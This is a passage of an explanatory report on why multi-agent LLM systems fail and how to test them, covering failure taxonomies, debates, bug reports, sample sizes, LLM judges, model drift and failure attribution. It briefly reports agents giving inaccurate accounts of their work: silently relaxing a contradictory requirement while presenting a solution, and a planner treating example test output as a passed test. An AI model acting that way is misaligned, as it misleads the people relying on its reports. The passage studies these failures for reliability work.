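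Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. On competition mathematics, 84% of the answers that GPT-4.1 changed during debates were wrong after the change, but its accuracy still rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Agreement among the three agents may explain part of this gain.

Kraishan's experiment also suggests that noticing and recovering are different abilities. Agents that noticed a given kind of fault reached the expected result somewhat more often, but part of this difference came from which models noticed the fault. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were more likely than non-reasoning models to change their next action after a fault, but they noticed fewer faults and recovered no more often.

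The models in the debate experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and most answered without extended reasoning. A newer model may well have a higher *g* on a mathematics problem, where the question contains everything needed to answer it, but not on the kettle request, where the decision call's input lacks the recall letter.

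## How do these systems fail in practice?

Fault-injection experiments can't show which failures are common, because the experimenter chooses which faults to inject. To find out, researchers have read the traces of ordinary runs, sorted bug reports, and questioned people who build and run these systems. These methods give quite different answers, partly because each misses failures that another would catch.

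### Fourteen failure modes

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) began with 150 traces from five open-source systems, whose agents write software, solve mathematics problems or operate everyday apps. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines of text, and six experts each spent over 20 hours studying them. The experts worked without a preset list of failures. They noted whatever went wrong, grouped similar notes, and stopped when further traces revealed nothing new.

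To make the definitions usable by other people, three annotators completed three rounds in which they independently labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the end, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is high, but they had by then spent about ten hours discussing their disagreements. On traces from two new systems, kappa was 0.79.

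The resulting list, called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), has 14 failure modes in three groups. Cemri and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model label more traces. Their dataset now contains 1,642 traces from seven systems, 1,432 of them labelled only by o1. On traces that experts had also labelled, o1 found 77% of the failures the experts marked, and 83% of the failures it marked were correct.

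| Group | Failure modes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), breaking the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), leaving the assigned role (1.5%) | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) | 32.4% |
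| Verification | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 23.5% |

In some of these failures, the agents continue when they should stop. One mathematics problem about gift bows didn't say how much ribbon there was. One agent correctly replied that the problem had no solution without this information, but the other kept sending the same instruction to continue. Another problem asked how much a man had spent at a market. The agents found the right answer, $4,500, but then calculated how much money he had left and submitted $5,500.

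In a third run, an agent needed an access token (a code that lets a program use an account) to rate songs on Spotify. It sent a request to its supervisor, which looked up the account's passwords. The system then used a password as the token, and neither agent requested clarification.

An agent can damage a handoff by acting against its own reasoning. In one run, a system called HyperAgent had to repair a bug in a program that checks Python code. The agent that searched the code worked out the cause and wrote a possible repair, but it sent the planning agent only the relevant pieces of code. The planning agent then began to investigate how to repair the bug. The search agent had the information the planning agent needed but didn't pass it on, whereas the first call in the refund pipeline leaves out the recall because nothing tells it that recalls matter.

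Checks can also be too shallow. ChatDev, which imitates a software company with agents as managers, programmers and testers, wrote a chess program that compiled and passed review without any check of whether it followed the rules of chess. In another HyperAgent run, an agent wrote that its test output was "just an example", but the planner thanked it for running the test and treated the test as passed.

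### Is the design or the model to blame?

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from how people design the systems, so better models alone won't remove them. Their data partly support this. They ran ChatDev and MetaGPT, another simulated software company, on the same 100 programming tasks with the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and used o1 to mark the failures. It marked agents as failing to recognise when to stop in 94 ChatDev runs but only 3 MetaGPT runs. It also marked 130 verification failures in MetaGPT, compared with 29 in ChatDev.

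But the model mattered at least as much. Replacing Qwen2.5-Coder with the much weaker CodeLlama-7B raised the number of marked failures from 293 to 801 in ChatDev and from 213 to 580 in MetaGPT. CodeLlama, released in 2023, also affects the overall shares because its 200 runs average almost seven marked failures each. It repeated steps in 196 of those runs, which may be one reason why repeating steps is the most common failure in the table.

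The strongest models in the dataset, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are far behind current models, so the percentages are a poor guide to systems built today. Some of the failure modes still occur with newer models, though. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams of agents running on Claude models from 2026 often didn't run the assembled program on real data, which would count as checking too little under MAST.

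Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two systems, using what they had learned from the traces. In some ChatDev runs, a junior agent had ended a discussion before the chief executive agent agreed. Clearer role descriptions, which let only superiors end a conversation, raised the number of tasks solved from 8 to 11 out of 32. Sending work back for revision until the chief technology officer agent approved it raised the number to 13, which still left 19 tasks unsolved. In a system for mathematics problems, a better prompt raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the work among three specialised agents helped GPT-4o about as much, but the gain with GPT-4 was under one point and could be chance.

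A run can succeed even when its trace contains a failure. When Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, they found incorrect checks in 17–20% of the successful runs and 25–28% of the failed ones. Not recognising when to stop appeared only in failed runs, so they suggest it is especially harmful. However, the percentages suggest that this happened in only about four runs, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

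### Debates that end in the wrong answer

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of successes and failures in debates, where several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. The agents used open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and answered questions about medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,211 went beyond one round and ended in a wrong answer.

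Small OpenAI models did most of the labelling. Of the failed debates, 94.9% were labelled as failing to recover from mistakes and 83.4% as making a bad group decision. The first figure means little by itself, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct a mistake. Pitre and colleagues therefore also labelled 500 successful debates and compared them with the failed ones, adjusting for differences in the mix of questions.

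| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Group decision | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

The last two rows are specific errors within the broader types above them. Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates. The failed debates differed in that the agents settled on a wrong answer early or never reconsidered how they had understood the question. Some of this difference may come from the labelling. Pitre and colleagues hid the outcome from the model that labelled successful debates, but they describe no such precaution for the failed ones. A model told that a debate failed will probably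 report more failed recoveries.

Pitre and colleagues conclude that failed correction and bad consensus matter more than isolated mistakes in the first round, but their figures on opening answers complicate this. Excluding programming questions, the majority started wrong and stayed wrong in 40.6% of all debates, and started right but ended wrong in 3.6%, so about 92% of the failures began with a wrong majority. Debate seldom made a correct majority wrong, but it corrected only about a third of the wrong ones.

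Agents with the right answer also had trouble persuading the others. A minority that started with the right answer failed to change the outcome in 13.5% of all debates and succeeded in 5.8%.

The effects of changing the system also suggest that the opening answers matter. On two sets of questions that require linking several facts, letting the debating agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven didn't significantly change the failure rate. Reasoning errors became less common, but the larger groups suppressed more correct minority answers. Adding a hierarchy or explicit roles didn't significantly reduce failures either.

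This result may not extend to pipelines. Every agent in a debate receives the original question, so its details can't get lost between agents the way the customer's recall letter can in the refund pipeline.

### What developers report

Developers who use open-source software report bugs and request features by filing public *issues* with the project. For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 popular projects, up to November 2025. A model picked out those that seemed to concern multi-agent systems, and the researchers checked its choices by hand, which left 944 issues.

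The largest category was orchestration and execution (22.0%), in which agents ran in the wrong order, never stopped, or failed to hand over a task. It was followed by problems with memory and shared data (14.7%), requests for new features (13.2%), and programming errors (10.6%). Only 2.6% were communication issues. By contrast, misalignment between agents makes up 32.4% of the failures in the latest version of MAST, and 36.9% in an earlier version that Rehman and colleagues quote.

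Much of this difference comes from naming. Rehman and colleagues use "communication" for malformed messages, broken connections, wrongly labelled senders and undelivered messages. Their orchestration category includes 62 problems with coordination and handoffs, and their memory category includes 42 cases of lost context and 36 cases where agents couldn't see the same shared data. Adding these to the 25 communication issues gives 165, or about 17% of the total.

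The rest of the difference probably comes from what each method can detect. Someone reading a trace looks for anything the agents did wrong, while a developer files an issue after noticing a malfunction, and usually only if the project's code seems responsible. One user reported that a system with several agents in sequence ran only the first. In another system, the harness added the user's message to the conversation too late, so the agent that took over the task never received it. Both are faults in ordinary code, which a programmer can find and correct.

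A plausible wrong answer is much less likely to be reported as an issue than an obvious failure. The user may not notice it, and a developer who does may rewrite a prompt instead of reporting a bug. Rehman and colleagues classed only 20 of the 944 issues as incorrect results. That doesn't mean multi-agent systems seldom give wrong answers, because issue trackers omit failures that people don't notice or report.

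The two methods can also produce different descriptions of the same event. One user complained that the agents in CrewAI, a popular framework, did all their work twice in every run. Someone reading the trace would probably mark this as repeated steps, without knowing whether the model or the harness caused it. Ordinary programming errors may therefore have caused some of the strange behaviour in MAST.

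Developers often couldn't explain a failure even when they had access to the code. Rehman and colleagues could identify a cause for 57.2% of the issues and a solution for 45.2%, although many of the others were feature requests or had closed without a proper discussion. In 27 of the 128 issues they classed as unsolved, people had trouble reproducing the problem. One such fault appeared only occasionally, when a team of agents passed a task to one of its members. It took substantial investigation to find that agents were sharing a single copy of the model's connection object.

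### What companies report

Companies with working products mostly describe how they control failures. Pan and colleagues conducted 20 interviews and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in live or pilot use in 2025. Reliability was the top challenge, but the survey evidence for this is thin. Only 29 people answered the question. About 11 of them ranked "core technical performance" first, but that category also includes speed and scale.

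Seven of the teams interviewed had incomplete tests and relied on experts to review outputs while they built better tests. Five found that their systems made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, especially when a system combined different kinds of data. Five had trouble connecting their systems to older software with its own security and compliance rules. Some teams reported more than one of these problems.

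Most of the teams surveyed keep people closely involved. Of the 60 systems for which respondents answered, 68% run at most 10 steps before a human intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. Of 31 respondents, 74% rely on human evaluation, which Pan and colleagues describe as the main method. A person who corrects an agent after four steps prevents a failure that would appear in the trace of an unattended run, so the survey can't show how often the agents themselves go wrong. It also leaves out most abandoned projects, and its respondents came largely from events and professional networks linked to the researchers.

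Human review doesn't catch every mistake in time. The team with the insurance-approval pipeline learns about some only from their consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. Most agents get feedback more slowly than coding agents do.

Upgrading a model can also break a system, because teams write their prompts, harness and tests around the behavior of a particular model. Pan and colleagues report that some teams had to keep old models running alongside new ones for this reason, though they cite only one team and don't say how many others did so. The same problem discourages teams from training a model on their own data, since they would have to repeat the work with each new version.

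*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 27 companies with AI products. Of these, 17 had low confidence that model updates improved their products, 7 had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. A company without criteria can't easily tell whether an update improved or broke its product, so the low confidence may reflect how little the companies measure as well as how often updates cause harm.

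Lu and colleagues also built a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies to see how agents handle real business work. They tested six models in four commercial agent products. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 64.4 out of 100. The same model scored 53.5 in OpenAI's Codex, so changing only the harness can make a system noticeably worse.

Many of the mistakes were hard to spot without knowing the business. When a purchasing task had contradictory requirements, most responses relaxed one of them without saying so and presented a solution. Some investment reports gave a market's size as $50 billion in the summary and $80 billion later. In tasks about clinical trials, agents responded correctly to a single adverse event but failed to account for earlier ones, so they missed the point at which the rules required a patient to leave the trial. Agents that compiled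 tables from several documents often copied a number correctly but put it in the wrong row or column. This affected about 5% of entries when there were fewer than 20 figures and about 25% when there were more than 100.

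## What can a test establish, and how many runs does it take?

If a tax calculator gives the right answer for one return, it will keep giving that answer until somebody changes the program. But the shop can send the refund pipeline the kettle email and get a correct reply, then send the same email an hour later and get a refusal, even though nobody at the shop has changed anything.

### Why the same prompt gives different text

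Some of this variation is deliberate, but the same prompt often produces different text even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis from Thinking Machines Lab, traces the problem to the way servers handle many requests at once.

The explanation starts with rounding, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. A computer that kept only three digits would compute 1230 + 23.4 as 1250, because the full answer, 1253.4, doesn't fit. Real computers keep more digits but still round, so (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

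The order of the additions varies because a server collects requests from many customers into a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides the additions among a chip's many cores. With few requests, for instance, it may split one long sum across several cores so that none are idle. A customer's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. A common assumption was that the order varies because the cores work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated a matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, every result was identical.

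The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But once the model picks a different token, the rest of the text can diverge. Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's date of birth, were the same in every run. Then 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

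The lab then rewrote the relevant software so that it adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42.

*Vosti* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running open-weight models, both added a mode of this kind in under a year, and that DeepSeek built the technique into the training software for its V4 model. In vLLM the mode is optional, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists the Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips that support it. *Vosti* also found that both modes still produced mismatches in the model's scores for the next token when other things varied, such as how the server splits up a long prompt and whether it reuses earlier computations.

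Slowness has probably limited the use of modes for repeatable output. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%, and suggested that this may be why such modes were largely confined to debugging and verification in January 2026. In November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported that existing modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, and presented a method that takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. Exact repetition may therefore soon add little delay for builders who run an open-weight model themselves, but customers of a closed model have to wait for its provider to offer it.

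Exact repetition lets a programmer reproduce a failure at will, but it helps much less with testing. A correct reply to an email that says "send me my money back" doesn't guarantee a correct reply to one that says "I would like a refund", because the two are different inputs.

### How many runs are enough?

Since the shop can't test every possible email, a test can only estimate how often the pipeline fails. Suppose the shop tests 300 randomly chosen emails and every reply is right. A pipeline with a 1% failure rate would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of answering all 300 correctly. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* runs without a failure give an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* at that confidence level, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs. After only 20, the failure rate could still be almost 14%.

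A good pipeline can easily fail this test. One that fails once in 200 runs on average, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs to support the same claim, and one that allows two needs 628.

Comparing two versions of a pipeline usually takes even more runs, because both success rates are uncertain. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true success rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's *power*), while mistaking equal versions for different ones only 5% of the time, the shop needs about this many runs of each version:

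*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Success rates to tell apart | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 200 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 90% and 92% | 3,200 |
| 90% and 91% | 13,500 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 4,700 |

If one version of a system succeeds 90% of the time and another 92%, and each is run 100 times, the worse version will score higher in about a quarter of comparisons. A builder who tries several small changes to a prompt and keeps whichever scores best on 100 examples is therefore choosing largely by luck.

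Running both versions on the same emails makes an improvement easier to detect, because many emails are easy for both or hard for both. If the new version corrects 4% of the replies and spoils 2%, about 1,200 emails are enough to detect the improvement. Repeating the same emails is less useful. The shop could reach 3,200 runs with 100 emails and 32 attempts at each, but if the system always succeeds or always fails on any given email, the last 31 attempts at each add no information.

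Repeated attempts can measure consistency. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), reports *pass^k*, the probability that an agent solves a task in all of *k* attempts. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time solves it eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To do so 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of 98.7% per attempt. A different measure, *pass@k*, is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, which is practically 100% for the same agent over eight attempts. *Pass@k* makes sense when something can pick out the successful attempt, such as a set of tests for a program. It would overstate the reliability of the refund pipeline, which sends each customer only one reply.

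Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in pass^k. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth has an average and a pass^8 of 90%. An agent that solves every task 90% of the time has the same average but a pass^8 of 43%. The first agent is easier to use because a builder can find the tasks it fails on and send them to a person.

### Only for inputs like those in the test

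All of these calculations assume that future emails come from the same mix as the test emails. The pipeline might wrongly refuse every late refund for a recalled item but get everything else right. If one email in 1,000 asks for such a refund, a random sample of 300 emails has a 74% chance of containing none. The shop would then get 300 clean runs and correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1% (it is 0.1%). If a manufacturer later recalls a popular kettle and one email in ten asks for this kind of refund, the failure rate rises to 10%, although the pipeline hasn't changed.

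*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) therefore argues that a claim about reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. For the shop, the conditions would include what customers write about and how often. The shop can also test rare cases deliberately. Testing 300 emails about recalled items would let it estimate an upper limit on the failure rate for recalls, however rare they are among live emails, but only if someone has thought to test recalls.

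### Who decides whether a reply is right?

A test also needs an *oracle*, something that decides whether an output is right. For a tax calculator, the oracle can be a list of correct answers. But thousands of differently worded emails could correctly grant the same refund, so the shop can't compare the pipeline's reply with a single expected text. Many companies have people grade the replies, but telling 90% from 92% means grading 6,400 of them, which takes about 107 hours at one minute each. Many builders therefore use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades the output of another.

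The judge's mistakes also affect the calculations above. Suppose a judge misses 40% of wrong replies and flags 3% of right ones. For a pipeline that is right 90% of the time, it reports a success rate of 91.3%. This is close to the true rate, but nearly a third of the replies it flags are right. The judge's mistakes also shrink the 2-point difference between versions that are right 90% and 92% of the time to about 1.1 points, so detecting it takes about 9,000 runs per version instead of 3,200.

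If people grade some of the same replies, the shop can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. With *d* for the share of wrong replies that the judge detects and *f* for the share of right replies that it flags:

true failure rate = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In the example, the judge flags 8.7% of replies, so the true failure rate is (0.087 − 0.03)/(0.6 − 0.03) = 10%. Estimating *d* requires wrong replies, however, and a good pipeline produces few.

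A clean test is also weaker evidence when the judge misses failures. If people check every run the judge flags out of 300 and find no real failure, the 1% limit applies only to failures the judge can detect. If the judge detects 60% of failures, the limit on all failures is about 1.7%. At 37%, the detection rate of Fox and colleagues' better method for finding omissions, it would be 2.7%. If a judge never detects that a reply ignored the recall, more runs won't help, because the judge counts that failure as a success every time.

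Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that mistakes in judging also combine with mistakes earlier in the test. In August 2026 Caban proposed a model with three layers: the choice of tasks, the simulation of users, and the judging. If *V*₁, *V*₂ and *V*₃ are the shares of valid information that survive each layer, then:

*V*total ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

If bad tasks remove 30% of the information in a test, unrealistic users remove 20% of the rest, and bad judging removes 25% of what remains, the test would keep at most 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75).

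Studies have found errors in both the tasks and the simulated users. Caban cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven of them. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks about booking flights. Another study compared real people with LLMs playing customers. The agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

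There is less evidence about the judging. Caban couldn't estimate *V*₃ for any of the five benchmark set-ups in the paper. Most of them use a fixed scoring rule, and nobody has published a comparison with human graders for the one that partly uses an LLM. Of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 didn't report how well their graders agreed after allowing for chance. Caban chose these papers to illustrate different problems, so the proportion isn't an estimate for the whole field.

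The multiplication is less well supported than the evidence about tasks and users. Caban presents it as a heuristic, and the losses of 30%, 20% and 25% are only an illustration. Like the rule for chains of LLM calls, it assumes that errors are independent. If valid information means the share of test cases that nothing has spoiled, anywhere from 25% to 70% could survive, depending on how the errors overlap, so the product is not a true upper limit. Caban is concerned that it may be too optimistic when models from one provider do several of the jobs, because they may share the same biases. Errors can also cancel out in the final score, for example if the simulated customers are too difficult and the judge is too lenient. To measure the error in a score, the shop would have to compare it with what happens to real customers.

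### Results that expire

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test, and a builder who uses a hosted model doesn't control when that model changes. The provider can update the serving software, move the model to other chips or store its weights less precisely, all without changing its name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this drift from the secret replacement of one model with another. A provider may sincerely consider the model behind a label such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to be the same model, even though its configuration has changed since it was tested.

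In September 2025, Anthropic documented a serious case in which three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs Claude made its answers worse. Users had begun to report worse or inconsistent answers in August, but this at first looked like normal variation (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and put mitigations in place. By then the bugs had gone undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

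The harness can change too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in spring 2026. In March the company lowered the agent's default level of reasoning to make it faster. Later that month it added code to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent kept losing its record of why it had done things. In April the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the agent's messages. Users found the agent less capable, although the model's weights and the service for outside developers had not changed.

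The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. The new line in the prompt went through several weeks of internal testing without a problem. One test showed a 3% drop only when the company removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. A drop this small is easy to miss, because telling a success rate of 87% from one of 90% takes about 1,800 runs per version.

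*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often hosted models change. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer particular models, and looked for shifts in the probabilities of the reply's first token that were much larger than the usual fluctuation. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because their weights are public. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. A dated version of GPT-4o on OpenAI's service showed no change between June and December 2025, while GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure showed one.

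Most of these changes remain unexplained. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. Some may be harmless, since in one case the probabilities stayed the same and only how the software divides text into tokens seems to have changed.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues later developed a cheaper method that needs only the text of the replies. They look for short prompts where two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that repeated requests get different answers even at temperature zero. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the model always picks the same token. They tested 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the two studies used different endpoints and thresholds. The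 provider Together AI had announced one of the changes, in which it redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that an endpoint can look healthy by the usual measures, such as speed and uptime, while the model's behaviour changes. They also found that the same model can be much more stable with one provider than with another.

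Hourly checks with the method based on ties would cost the shop about 50 cents per endpoint per year. They would show whether its model had changed, but not whether refunds had become worse. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend retesting the affected parts after any change to a model, prompt, tool or policy, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. The shop would then need another 300 runs to restore its limit of 1%, or thousands to rule out a 2-point drop.

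### Measuring more than the success rate

A success rate also leaves out much of what the shop would want to know, such as whether two customers with the same request get the same answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics for them. These are examples, with 1 as the best possible score:

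| Dimension | Question | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated attempts at a task end the same way? | Average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed |
| Robustness | Does the agent cope with changed conditions? | Accuracy with reworded instructions divided by accuracy with the original ones, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence show when it will fail? | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is its stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
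| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations) |

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent succeeds in all five attempts, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. It also scores 1 if the agent fails every time, because the metric is meant to be independent of accuracy. With only five attempts, the score slightly overstates consistency. If each attempt were a coin toss, the score would average 0.2 instead of 0.

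An agent that says it is 90% confident scores 0.99 for predictability if it succeeds and 0.19 if it fails. Rabanser and colleagues also measure separately whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate and whether it helps people decide which results to check. An agent that always claims 80% confidence and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which results to check. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately, because an average would hide a rare disaster.

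The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used τ-bench and GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent tried every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

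Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but their results still varied from one attempt to the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents coped well with failing tools and reformatted data, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded. On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

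Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways if that accuracy is below 100%. One objection is that agents will become reliable anyway as models become more capable, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at 100% accuracy but point out that agents are still far from that on realistic tasks.

The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is less firm than the separate results. The two scores measure different things, so the size of the gap depends partly on their formulas, and each benchmark used only one harness. Earlier researchers had also found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised accuracy considerably and made the agents look better calibrated, because an agent that confidently gives a right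 answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. With only 26 tasks, a success rate near 90% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points as an estimate for similar tasks, even if five attempts measured each task perfectly.

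## Why is it hard to find the component at fault?

To find a fault in ordinary software, programmers routinely start by running the program again with the same input to reproduce the failure. Then they bisect. They check the program's state halfway through to see whether the error entered before or after that point, and repeat the check on the half that contains it. Once only a few lines remain, they inspect the values those lines worked on, change the code, and confirm that the failure is gone.

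Most of this routine fails in the refund pipeline. Suppose a customer complains that the shop refused a refund for a recalled kettle. The programmer sends the same email through the pipeline again, and this time the reply promises the refund. The fault is still there, but the new run doesn't show it. Bisecting the original trace doesn't work well, because someone has to judge whether the note halfway through was right, and a note that omits the recall letter looks fine to anyone who hasn't just read the email. Inspection shows what each call wrote but not why. If the second call wrote "No refund after 60 days", the programmer can't tell from the trace whether it missed the exception or treated it as irrelevant. Changing one prompt also alters the input of every later call, so a correct reply afterwards could be due to the change or to luck.

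### Two definitions of the step at fault

*Failure attribution* means naming the component and step responsible for a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define this formally. Let *τ* be a run, with *Z*(*τ*) = 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the mistaken action of component *i* at step *t* with a correct one, and let *τ*⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ be the run that follows. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

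*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

The result of correcting a step depends on what happens afterwards. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions are correct too. Taken literally, this would make the first mistake in almost any run decisive, even if it was harmless, because the assumption removes all later mistakes. Their annotators instead looked for mistakes serious enough to cause the failure. A more practical interpretation is that one step is corrected and the real components then continue, possibly making further mistakes.

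Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead define the step at fault as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. This definition takes into account which components are supposed to catch mistakes. If an agent invents a fact and a later verifier that is supposed to catch such inventions misses it, the verifier is at fault, because the run could still have succeeded until then.

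In the kettle failure, both definitions identify the first call as the one at fault. It left out the recall letter, a complete note would have led to a refund, and no later call could have restored the missing fact. Suppose the shop adds a fifth call to compare the draft reply with the customer's email and stop any reply that overlooks something important, but this call approves the refusal. The decisive error is still in the first call, which suggests rewriting the extraction prompt, but failure now becomes inevitable only at the fifth, which suggests rewriting the checker's prompt instead.

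Neither definition covers the case where the programmer forgot to mention recalls in the first prompt. The first call followed its instructions, so arguably no step in the trace contains a mistake.

### The Who&When benchmark

To test whether models can do this work, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The questions came from GAIA and from AssistantBench, a set of web tasks. In 126 of the runs, a program assembled a team of agents for the question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs have 5 to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code.

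Three experts divided the runs among themselves and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels, which they discussed until all three agreed. They then checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using an LLM judge to find the error in a trace, mainly with GPT-4o. The judge read the whole trace at once, read one step at a time until it found an error, or bisected the trace by repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole trace was best for identifying the agent at fault, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading one step at a time was best for identifying the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest traces, all three methods were almost always wrong about the step.

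GPT-4o's low accuracy as a judge on the Magentic-One runs was partly due to a poor prompt. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised it from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and adding a reminder of the annotators' guidelines.

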